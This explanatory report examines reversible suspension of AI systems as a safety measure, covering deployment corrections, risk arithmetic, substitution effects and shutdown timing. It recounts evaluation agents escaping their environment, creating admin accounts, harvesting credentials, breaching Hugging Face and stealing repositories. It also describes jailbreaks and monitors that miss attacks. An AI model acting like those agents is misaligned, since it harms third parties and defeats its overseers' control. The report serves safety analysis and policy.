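# Reversible Suspension and Delayed Redeployment of AI Systems as Safety Measures

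## What does it mean to suspend an AI system without removing its capability?

Suspending an AI system means stopping it, or withdrawing access to it, while keeping everything needed to run it again. Developers and governments do this when a system proves more dangerous, or easier to misuse, than its developer expected. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By 1 July, Fable 5 was back in service worldwide. Whether suspension makes anyone safer is debatable, because the capability remains and the system may return.

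### Weights, inference and access

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The developer holds the trained model as a set of files.

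Inference means running a trained model. A computer loads the model's weights, takes in a request and calculates a response. Ordinary inference does not change the weights.

Most users never handle a model's weights and instead use a system built around one or more models. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Users reach such a system through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that ranges from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to models whose weights anyone may download. Unless the weights can be downloaded, the company running the model decides who may send requests and which requests to answer.

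Switching off an AI service affects only access and inference. The company stops accepting requests or shuts down the servers that process them, but the model's files remain in storage and retain everything learned in training. To bring the service back, the company loads the same files onto suitable chips and restores access, with no new training. Developers also use their own models internally, so a model may remain in use after the public loses access to it.

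### From slower service to deletion

Much of the current vocabulary for these measures comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams's *Deployment corrections* (2023). They expected testing before release to miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to extend a model after its release. They therefore adapted cybersecurity teams' methods for handling incidents, and proposed restrictions that a developer could prepare in advance and impose on a model already in use. They sorted these into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, limits on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also uses the term "deployment corrections".

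Rollback, which means replacing a deployed model with an earlier version, is not a separate item in the 2023 list. O'Brien and colleagues treat it as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service. The list below adds rollback and orders the main measures roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What the developer does | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower service | Caps the number of prompts, outputs or users in a given time | Raising the cap; a user may also spread the work over several accounts |
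| Blocked accounts | Bars particular users, or everyone outside an approved list | Lifting the bar; a barred user may also open a new account or break into an approved one |
| Disabled function | Filters outputs, or removes a feature such as web browsing | Switching the function back on; where the block is a filter, a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version into service | Redeploying the newer version, if the developer has kept its weights |
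| Suspension of the whole system | Withdraws the model from all users, or cuts power to its servers | Restoring power, loading the weights and reopening access |
| Deletion of the weights | Destroys every copy it holds | Finding a surviving copy, or training the model again |

The order is loose, since blocking one account affects the public less than slowing the service for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues intended developers to combine the measures to suit the danger. One of their hypothetical cases requires no change to the model itself. A company raises the number of prompts it allows per hour, and users build autonomous agents that depend on the higher limit. Some of those agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the lower limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety, spends several months identifying the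 culprits and adding restrictions against them, and then lifts it.

A disabled function can be mistaken for a lost capability. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. O'Brien and colleagues list this training among the ways to remove a dangerous capability, but add in a note that it only steers the model away from dangerous outputs. Someone who finds a way around the refusal may still be able to get the knowledge from the model.

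In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The update was meant to make conversation feel more natural, but users reported that the model flattered them, endorsed plainly false statements and abandoned correct answers under slight pressure. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on misbehaving models, calls the rollback the first documented emergency intervention of its kind. That is true only under a narrow definition, because O'Brien and colleagues had already cited two complete withdrawals: Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up.

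Deletion is the only measure in the table aimed at the weights themselves. Even so, a developer that deletes the weights but keeps the training data and code can repeat the training, at great expense. The 2023 list accounts for this by defining decommissioning to include destroying the data, systems and other assets associated with the model.

Later writers have kept the graded approach. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines an off-switch for a commercial AI platform as a set of documented procedures for limiting the rate of use, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice and, under specified catastrophic conditions, terminating the platform.

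### What the phrase "kill switch" runs together

A kill switch is any prepared means of stopping a system on demand. Perez objects to the phrase because it makes stopping sound like one decisive technical act. His analysis focuses on the institutional questions of who may order a stop, what evidence should trigger it, and whose knowledge counts. The phrase also obscures differences in what a stop does to the system, four of which affect whether a suspension reduces risk.

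Ways of shutting down an AI system differ in how fast the system stops and whether its capability still exists afterward. They also differ in the restart delay, which is the shortest time in which the developer could make the system available again, and the restart condition, which is what someone must show or change before the system may return.

A measure can score high on one of these and low on the rest. Cutting the power to a data centre may stop a model quickly, but it sets no condition for the model's return and leaves the stored weights intact. O'Brien and colleagues count a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it as part of shutdown. The moratorium sets a condition for restarting a model but does not itself stop one that is running. Deletion removes the capability, but it could be slow if copies and backups sit in several places.

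The withdrawal of June 2026 shows why it matters to separate the restart delay from the total time a system spends offline. Fable 5 was unavailable to the general public for almost three weeks. Anthropic had kept the model, so the long absence was due to the conditions for restoring access and can hardly be explained by the work of reloading it. During that time, Anthropic trained a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful, to stop the bypass that had prompted the government's order. Access then returned in stages.

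Lawmakers have focused more on stopping AI systems than on what happens afterward. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the seven fully specified what an operator must preserve after a stop or when operation may resume, so a company could comply with all of them and still not know when it may restart its system.

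### Three meanings of "safety measure"

People who argue over whether suspension counts as a safety measure may have different tests in mind.

The least demanding test is whether suspension lowers expected harm compared with leaving the system running. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. If a running system has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 million in damage over the next month, and suspension cuts that chance to 0.5 per cent, expected harm falls from $2 million to $500,000. The suspension passes even though some risk remains, perhaps because thieves could steal the weights. Perez uses "risk reduction" in much this way, for measures that lower the likelihood or size of a harm, and includes stop mechanisms among them.

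A lawyer or compliance officer may mean instead that the suspension satisfies a duty. The European Union's AI Act, as Perez describes it, obliges organisations using high-risk systems to suspend them when they have reason to believe there is a serious risk. Companies also make their own promises in published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades those documents partly on whether the company commits to halting development until its controls are adequate, and whether it sets out conditions and a process for withdrawing models already deployed. A suspension can follow the rules exactly without reducing harm if would-be misusers move to an equally capable rival. Withdrawing a model can also reduce harm when no rule requires it.

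The most demanding test of a suspension is whether it would deal with the danger on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that an off switch is practical and effective in many settings, but says it is enough only if people identify the dangerous activity in time, the activity is confined to components they can reach, and interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. Stopping a model does not necessarily stop a larger process it was part of, or reverse what has already happened. Few safeguards of any sort would pass this test, but one that fails it can still be worth having as part of what engineers call defence in depth, the layering of independent safeguards so that others remain when one fails.

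The debate over the kill-switch bill shows how easy it is to confuse the tests. The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, said "it is imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and reported concerns that models might one day become sophisticated enough to bypass the switch. Both can be right, because Lieu's remark requires only that having the switch is better than lacking it, and DW's doubts are only about whether the switch is enough. They would disagree if one of them held that the switch would leave expected harm unchanged or make it worse.

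### Why a developer cannot suspend published weights

Everything so far assumes that the developer controls the copies of the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by releasing the weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own or rented computers without sending requests to the developer, so the developer has no accounts to block or service to slow down. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and they don't have to install the developer's later corrections.

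Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. A determined person can still get the model from anyone who saved or reposted it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude downloadable models from their framework because the restrictions they propose would be largely unenforceable.

After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security staff wanted AI help in analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Independence from a provider helped the defenders here, but an attacker running the same model would be just as free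 from outside control.

This limit also applies to highly capable models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The important decision for open-weight developers therefore comes before they publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying release to concrete safety tests and deferring it if a model cannot pass them. For weights already in circulation, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools that trace harmful models and their actions back to their origin. These tools would help investigators but would not recall any copies.

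A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. Some developers share weights with partner companies, and O'Brien and colleagues advise them to require by contract that the partner carry out any restriction the developer orders. A developer has no such remedy if its weights are stolen. It could suspend its own service within minutes, but the stolen copy would keep running. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

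## How can a measure that can be undone lower the chance of harm?

A dangerous model in storage harms nobody unless someone steals it or runs it again. People who want to misuse a system need access to it when they act, and a system that does harm on its own has to be running. Suspension temporarily removes that access or stops the system. In the meantime, the developer can repair the system and other people can prepare for what it can do. The chance of harm over a year can therefore fall, even though the weights survive and the system is later redeployed.

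### Misuse that takes weeks

A temporary stop protects best against harms that take a long time to carry out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice develop a dangerous pathogen. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit. In this example, the novice would need to work for at least two weeks, and perhaps months, with the assistant's help along the way.

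The paper then simulates what happens when someone finds a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards on any request, so the assistant behaves as if it had none. Risk starts to rise at once but takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attempts to cause harm take time to finish. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, which on these numbers is soon enough to keep risk below the limit. It would do this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

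The paper describes its calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people attempt misuse, which looks generous because a working jailbreak might well attract more attempts. The paper also leaves open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days. Cutting off a user's access partway through an attempt stops further progress but does not take back what the user has already learned.

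### A simple model of the risk

Some arithmetic shows where a reduction in risk would come from. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A hazard rate is the chance per month that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a standard formula turns the total into a probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month lasting a year. The total is 0.12, so the probability of harm within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 per cent.

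For a suspended system, suppose that harm arrives at rate λ while the system is available, λ0 while it is suspended and λ1 after it returns. The rate λ0 stands for residual risk, such as theft of the weights or misuse inside the company. Some would-be misusers will turn to other systems during the suspension, and s is the share of the original risk that moves with them. If the suspension lasts T months out of a total of H, the probability of at least one harm is:

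1 − exp(−[λ0·T + s·λ·T + λ1·(H − T)])

The first two terms cover the suspension, and the third covers the months after it. Suppose a system has a hazard of 0.02 a month over a year and is suspended for the first month. Suppose also that the residual rate is 0.002 and a quarter of the risk moves elsewhere.

| Case | Total hazard over 12 months | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No suspension | 0.02 × 12 = 0.240 | 21.3% |
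| One-month suspension, no repair | 0.002 + 0.005 + (0.02 × 11) = 0.227 | 20.3% |
| One-month suspension, with a repair that halves the later rate | 0.002 + 0.005 + (0.01 × 11) = 0.117 | 11.0% |
| Same repair after one month, no suspension | 0.02 + (0.01 × 11) = 0.130 | 12.2% |

Switching the system off for a month and returning it unchanged lowers the chance of harm by only one percentage point. Adding the repair cuts the chance almost in half. But a developer could get most of that reduction by making the same repair while the system stays online, as the last row shows.

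The benefit of the repair therefore counts as an effect of the suspension only if the developer would not otherwise have made the repair. In that case, the suspension lowers the chance of harm from 21.3 to 11.0 per cent. If the developer would have finished the repair after three months with the system running, the chance of harm without a suspension would be 13.9 per cent, so the suspension lowers it by about three percentage points. If the repair takes one month either way, the suspension lowers it by about one point.

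In an imagined safety case, the developer updates its model and classifiers against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours without taking anything offline. *Rapid Response* (2024) studies this approach of adapting defences after seeing a few examples of a new attack. The paper's conditions for success are demanding: the developer has to find a new jailbreak before malicious users exploit it and then update the system promptly, and how much the approach helps depends on how much damage a single failure can do. Suspending the system adds little where those conditions hold.

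A company earning money from a running system may keep putting off a repair. Taking the system offline gives the company a reason to hurry, particularly if someone else has made the repair a condition of bringing the system back. Anthropic trained its new classifier while Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, though it is unclear from this alone how quickly it would have done so with the model still in service.

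### When waiting adds risk

Gan models a different kind of pause, in which an AI company temporarily stops building stronger models but keeps its current one in service. He follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan's pause stops the step hazard while the state hazard continues.

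A month of such a pause is worthwhile if what people learn during it reduces future hazard by more than the hazard of the month itself. Gan writes the net saving as mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, measured as the fraction by which it reduces later hazards, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard during the pause. At the start of his scenario these are about 0.086, 1.386 and 0.002, so each month of pause produces a net saving of about 0.117. A twelve-month pause at that point lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Late in the scenario the current model is already dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, so from about month 16 a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

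These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in such units. The argument doesn't depend on the figures, though. If research achieves nothing during the pause, m is zero and only the extra exposure remains.

Suspending a deployed system lowers w. The system no longer does harm in ordinary use, so a month of waiting carries only the residual risk plus any risk that has moved to substitutes. In the illustration above, w falls from 0.02 to 0.007 a month, so less has to be learned in that month to justify the wait.

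Gan's reasoning also shows that the illustration assumes a fixed calendar of twelve months, so a month offline replaces a month of service. If the developer instead plans twelve months of service and adds the lost month at the end, the system still runs for twelve months. With no repair, total hazard then rises from 0.240 to 0.247, and the chance of harm rises slightly, to 21.9 per cent.

### Postponed harm and avoided harm

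The same problem arises when misusers are willing to wait. A criminal who planned to use the system in March may use it in April instead. In the model, a suspension permanently removes the hazard for that period, but part of that hazard may only be postponed.

In the illustration, 0.005 of the suspended month's original 0.02 moves to other systems, which leaves 0.015 for people who neither switch nor act. If all of them wait and try again after the system returns unrepaired, the total rises to 0.242 and the chance of harm to 21.5 per cent. That is slightly worse than never suspending, because the residual risk is added to the total. If the developer has made the repair by then, the returning misusers' attempts are half as likely to succeed, and the chance of harm is 11.7 per cent, close to the 11.0 per cent in the table. Attackers' patience therefore seriously weakens the case for a pause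 alone, but does much less to weaken the case for a pause with a repair.

Delay prevents some harm. A person acting in anger may calm down, a fraudster may miss the event that made a scheme possible, and police may catch someone in the meantime. People who were only casually interested will not bother to come back. None of this applies to a well-funded group with a fixed goal, which may be the kind of group the developer fears most.

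Delay can still be useful if it leaves time for something else to change. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this gap, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. A suspension could lengthen the gap a little if the suspended system is ahead of what attackers can get elsewhere.

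### When misusers go elsewhere

Substitution, in which would-be misusers move to other systems, is in some ways a harder objection than patience, because repairing the suspended system does not make the other systems safer. The illustration set s at 0.25. With the other numbers unchanged, a suspension reduces risk during the month only if s is below 0.9. Above that, the risk that moves elsewhere plus the residual risk exceeds the original risk.

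The formula also allows s to be 1 or more. If a rival system is equally capable but has weaker safeguards, people who switch to it become more likely to succeed. Ordinary customers switch too. O'Brien and colleagues warned that competitors that care less about safety may outpace a company that withdraws a model as a precaution.

Researchers have measured substitution in a market where police took services offline against the operators' will. "Booters" are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim offline by flooding its connection with traffic. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found many alternatives still available. One replacement domain, registered in June 2018, was not used until after the seizure.

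A larger operation followed in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combines data on visits to the seized sites with millions of attack records. More than half of the sites came back under new addresses, after a median of one day, but their traffic was 80 to 90 per cent lower than before. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but this effect lasted about six weeks at most. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 made little difference.

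As a rough calculation, if the seized sites had accounted for 80 per cent of all attacks (an assumed figure), a fall of 20 to 40 per cent would mean that between half and three-quarters of their attacks still took place by another route. Within weeks, the model's s would have been close to 1.

Suspending an AI model differs from taking down booter services in ways that could make it more or less effective. Booter operators wanted to reopen at once and needed only a new domain. A developer that suspends its own model is cooperating, and nobody else can restore the service without the weights. Building a competitive replacement also costs far more than registering a domain. On the other hand, booter customers had to find a new and possibly fraudulent supplier, while a misuser who loses access to one leading AI system may already have accounts with two others.

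The reduction in risk therefore depends on how far the suspended system is ahead of the alternatives at the misuser's task. A model can lead on difficult mathematics but be no more useful to a fraudster than other models. If it is the only model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, s for that use may be close to zero on the day of the suspension.

The capability that a suspension withholds will not stay confined to the suspended system. Toner distinguishes between the most advanced systems at a given time and a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of building the most advanced system keeps rising, but the cost of matching a fixed level of capability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. She writes that a capability that first required a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip a couple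 of years later. A one-month suspension may therefore end before any substitute appears, but a substitute is likely to appear during a suspension that lasts a year. This means the benefit of a year-long suspension can't be estimated by multiplying the benefit of a one-month suspension by twelve.

The illustration also overstates the benefit of repair. It counts substitution only during the suspension, but a misuser who finds the returned system harder to abuse may also switch to another system. If a quarter of the risk removed by the repair moves to other systems, the later rate is 0.0125 instead of 0.01, and the chance of harm over the year is 13.5 per cent instead of 11.0. The same shift happens with a repair made while the system stays online, so it weakens the case for repairing one system in isolation more than the case for suspending it.

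Companies can reduce substitution by acting together. If a jailbreak works on several companies' systems and only one company fixes it, misusers can switch to the others. O'Brien and colleagues advise bringing in outside parties after an incident that is severe and likely to recur in other companies' models.

### Who makes better use of the time?

The rate after return, λ1, depends both on the developer's repair and on what others do during the suspension. Hospitals, banks and software companies can use the time to make themselves harder to harm. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure to expect AI-assisted attacks, building the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She presents these as a non-specialist's sketch. Several would clearly take much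 longer than a month.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures by the point at which they interrupt a harm. Avoidance measures discourage people who have a capability from using it dangerously. Defence measures block or reduce the initial damage from dangerous use, and remedial measures limit its later effects. The paper gives three reasons why these measures are needed alongside restrictions on AI systems: restrictions become less practical as smaller groups become able to train advanced models, they sometimes fail, and they block good uses along with bad ones. Many defences built during a suspension also protect against substitutes for the suspended model, which repairing that model would not do.

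Attackers can also use the time to collect jailbreaks to try on the day the system returns, or to become familiar with a rival system. The developer's own staff may become less careful once the alarm has passed, and officials may assume that a system allowed back into service must be safe. Such changes in how people behave can outweigh the benefit of a short suspension. In the illustration, without a repair, a rise of about 6 per cent in the later rate, from 0.020 to 0.0212 a month, is enough to cancel the benefit of the suspended month.

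Defenders also work faster in some areas than in others. A software company that learns of a specific flaw can often write a fix within days, so suspending the AI system for a month may give it ample time. Hospitals that run old equipment may need years to install the same fix. A developer deciding how long to suspend a system therefore needs to know what defenders will do during the suspension and how long that will take. Toner, who favours buying time, concedes that the time available may be too short, or the adaptations too difficult, to prevent enormous damage.

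### The value of keeping options open

The argument so far assumes that the developer knows the rates, which it usually does not. This uncertainty is another reason to suspend a system, because the developer can turn a harmless system back on, but leaving a dangerous one running may cause damage that nobody can repair.

Economists worked out the reasoning in the 1970s to deal with the destruction of natural environments. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. Later information about the land's worth can change the decision only if nobody has built over it. They showed that this chance to learn adds value to preservation beyond its expected average benefit. Economists call the extra "quasi-option value". It does not depend on any dislike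 of risk, so even someone who cares only about averages should count it.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result the same year, using the example of a planned ring road through the forests around Paris. A planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average and treats that average as certain will make irreversible decisions too often.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system brings benefits worth $2 million a month. Its developer finds signs of a flaw and thinks there is a one in five chance that it is serious. If it is, leaving the system on will cause an irreversible loss of $100 million within the first month. Running the system for a year would bring $24 million in benefits minus an expected loss of $20 million, for a net gain of $4 million. Keeping it off for the year would bring nothing. If these were the only two choices, the developer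 should leave it on.

A third choice is to suspend the system for a month and run a test that settles whether it is safe. Four times out of five, the system proves safe and returns for eleven months, which is worth $22 million. Otherwise it stays off. The average result is $17.6 million, which is $13.6 million better than leaving the system on. The gain comes entirely from being able to act on the test result, which suspension allows because the system can still be either restored or kept off.

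If the developer learns nothing during the month, suspending the system is worse than leaving it on. The developer gets $22 million minus the same average loss of $20 million, or $2 million. This is consistent with Gan's result that a pause without learning only adds to the risk.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) apply the option argument to AI. They distinguish learning about a technology by waiting, as research and testing proceed, from learning by doing, which matters because some effects appear only when many people use the technology. In their model, the scale of a technology can only increase, so going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. Waiting delays the benefits but can also allow time to reduce the harms, which in the model may be harder to mitigate at larger scale.

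The developer of a closed AI model can withdraw it after release, which makes mistakes easier to correct than with the technology in their paper, but withdrawal doesn't undo harm the model has already done. It also stops people from learning about the model through ordinary use. A month of laboratory tests may miss a flaw that appears only in long conversations with real users. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, partly because continued scaling had taught people so much about the technology. They were writing in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but their point about learning doesn't depend on there being no incidents. A developer can recover some of this learning by returning a system in stages, starting with a few closely monitored users.

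Even in economics, the option argument's clearest results concern all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. When the decision-maker can choose how much to do, the results need further conditions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to give up benefits at one time for benefits at another. Users are in a similar position if they cannot do without a service for a month, however good it is afterward.

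This argument no longer holds when waiting causes an irreversible loss. Suppose that hospitals use the system in the example to decide which emergency patients to treat first and have no adequate replacement. If patients die because the system is offline for the month, a good test result cannot undo those deaths. With the numbers above, leaving the system running would be better if the suspension caused an irreversible loss worth more than $13.6 million, even with the test. Waiting could also cause an irreversible loss if defenders were using the system to close security holes before criminals found them. In such cases either choice could do permanent harm, so the developer has to compare the two losses, each weighted by its probability, and cannot favor suspension just because the system can be switched back on.

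## How quickly and completely can a deployed system be stopped?

The calculations so far assumed that a suspended system stops immediately and everywhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so turning off one server does not stop them. In practice, the operator of a hosted system, which customers reach over the internet, has to stop it in several places. Some of these shutdowns take seconds, while others depend on people at other companies.

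### What each step leaves running

The quickest step is to refuse new requests. The operator's servers check each request before passing it to the model, and the operator can set them to reject everything. The model will still finish any answers it has already started, which for a chatbot usually takes seconds or minutes. An agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, may work for hours by calling the model repeatedly. If the operator rejects only new sessions, an agent that started earlier keeps working.

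The operator therefore also has to end the running sessions. This cuts the agent off from the model, but ordinary programs the agent has started can keep running. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing installed their own scripts and created administrator accounts on an internal service that supplied software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face. Ending the agents' sessions would not have removed the scripts or the accounts. A sudden stop can also leave a task half finished, such as a payment the agent has sent but not recorded.

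The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that does this. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and that the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

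An operator can revoke only the credentials it knows about and controls. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised package service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. They belonged to Hugging Face's users, so OpenAI could not revoke them. When OpenAI later discovered exposed credentials during its investigation, it had to contact Hugging Face to have them replaced.

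Many customers get a model through a cloud company that resells access or through another firm's product. The developer has to get each reseller to cut off access, and the model stays available there until the reseller does. *Beyond Training* finds that fifteen of twenty possible controls on running models already have a technical basis in commercial use. It judges them ready only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, and it rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself. Products that depend on the suspended model may stop working, or their makers may switch them to a rival's model, in which case an agent built on such a product could resume its task.

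Some users need a fallback before they lose the service. An emergency call centre that relies on a suspended model, for example, would need a replacement system or enough staff to work without one. Perez describes the same problem in chemical plants, where a sudden stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. If the fallback is an earlier version of the model, it may have the same flaw as the suspended one. Fable 5 already had a partial fallback before the government's order in June, because its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

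An operator can have little time to take a system down. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, according to the headline of a news report that Perez cites. An operator could hardly negotiate with resellers and find replacement systems for critical users in that time unless it had made the arrangements beforehand.

Even a complete stop does not reverse what an agent has already done, such as sending an email or leaking a password. In July, OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and switching the agents off did not undo the theft. In September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, was still asking OpenAI what had become of the data and credentials the models took. The operator has to repair the damage separately, by replacing credentials, restoring deleted files from backups and warning the people affected.

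### Stopping in time

A stop prevents a harm only if it takes effect before the harm is complete. Measured from the moment the dangerous activity begins, the condition is:

detection time + decision time + execution time < time the harm takes

Detection time lasts until a person or an automated monitor notices the activity. Decision time lasts from then until someone with the authority to stop the system decides to. Execution time covers the steps described above and is the only one of the three that a kill switch shortens.

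In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI lost most of its time detecting the problem and deciding what to do. On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal research network. They traced the scanning to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to discover the compromised package service, but it missed the significance of the messages agents were leaving one another there. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day. Hugging Face's own defenders had already stopped the intrusion, so a faster off switch at OpenAI would have made no difference by then.

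Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Casar writes that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after both alerts. In OpenAI's slightly different timeline, the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, after repairs to the package service. In both accounts, the evaluations were running again before anyone had addressed the agents' tendency to look for ways out.

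An agent can take many actions while people decide whether to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company's staff later analysed 17,000 of them. Over 48 hours, those alone would average about 350 an hour, or nearly 180 during a half-hour discussion.

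Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imagined AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably halt or reverse the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a correct instruction to stop can still fail because it comes too late.

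An operator that cannot stop a system faster can still slow the harm it causes. Perez points out that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a speed limit or a minimum gap between trains can ensure the train has enough time to stop. An operator could similarly cap the number of actions an agent may take each minute, or require a person's approval before the agent deletes files or moves money.

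### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the break-in, OpenAI set time limits for responding to alerts about its agents. Another AI system monitors the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get past security. OpenAI's report of 26 August sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

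On 27 June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need to show that the alert was false to let it continue, so it would stop if they were unsure. OpenAI wrote the rule for its internal training runs, evaluations and coding agents. Customers' use of its products has separate safeguards, which OpenAI says would have identified the July activity as unsafe.

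Press coverage in September described only the 30-minute target for the decision. Notification has its own 30-minute target, so a response that meets both could take an hour, plus the time needed to carry out the stop. If the stop takes five minutes, the system could be stopped 65 minutes after monitoring flags the activity.

An agent might take 20 minutes to copy a customer database and publish it. Even if the alert arrives instantly, staff who use their full 30 minutes will decide ten minutes too late. They could prevent the harm by deciding sooner, but the rule does not require them to. If the harm takes a day, a 65-minute response leaves almost 23 hours to spare, so staff could still stop it in time even if the monitor missed most of the activity. If the damage builds up evenly over the day and the monitor notices it immediately, less than 5 per cent will have occurred when the stop takes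 effect.

The July attack did some harm within half an hour and further harm hours later. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information. They did so three minutes later, and by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, working credentials were on a message board that other agents could read. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07, more than eleven hours after the upload. If the upload had been the first sign of trouble, a 65-minute response would have been too late to keep the credentials secret but early enough to prevent the later commands.

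OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught earlier activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, half an hour would have been ample time for a decision. But this is the company's own judgment about an attack it had already studied. Its monitoring may miss the preparations for a new attack, and a time limit on decisions would not help if nobody noticed them. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring give some reason for doubt. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in ten trials, and caught only eight of them every time.

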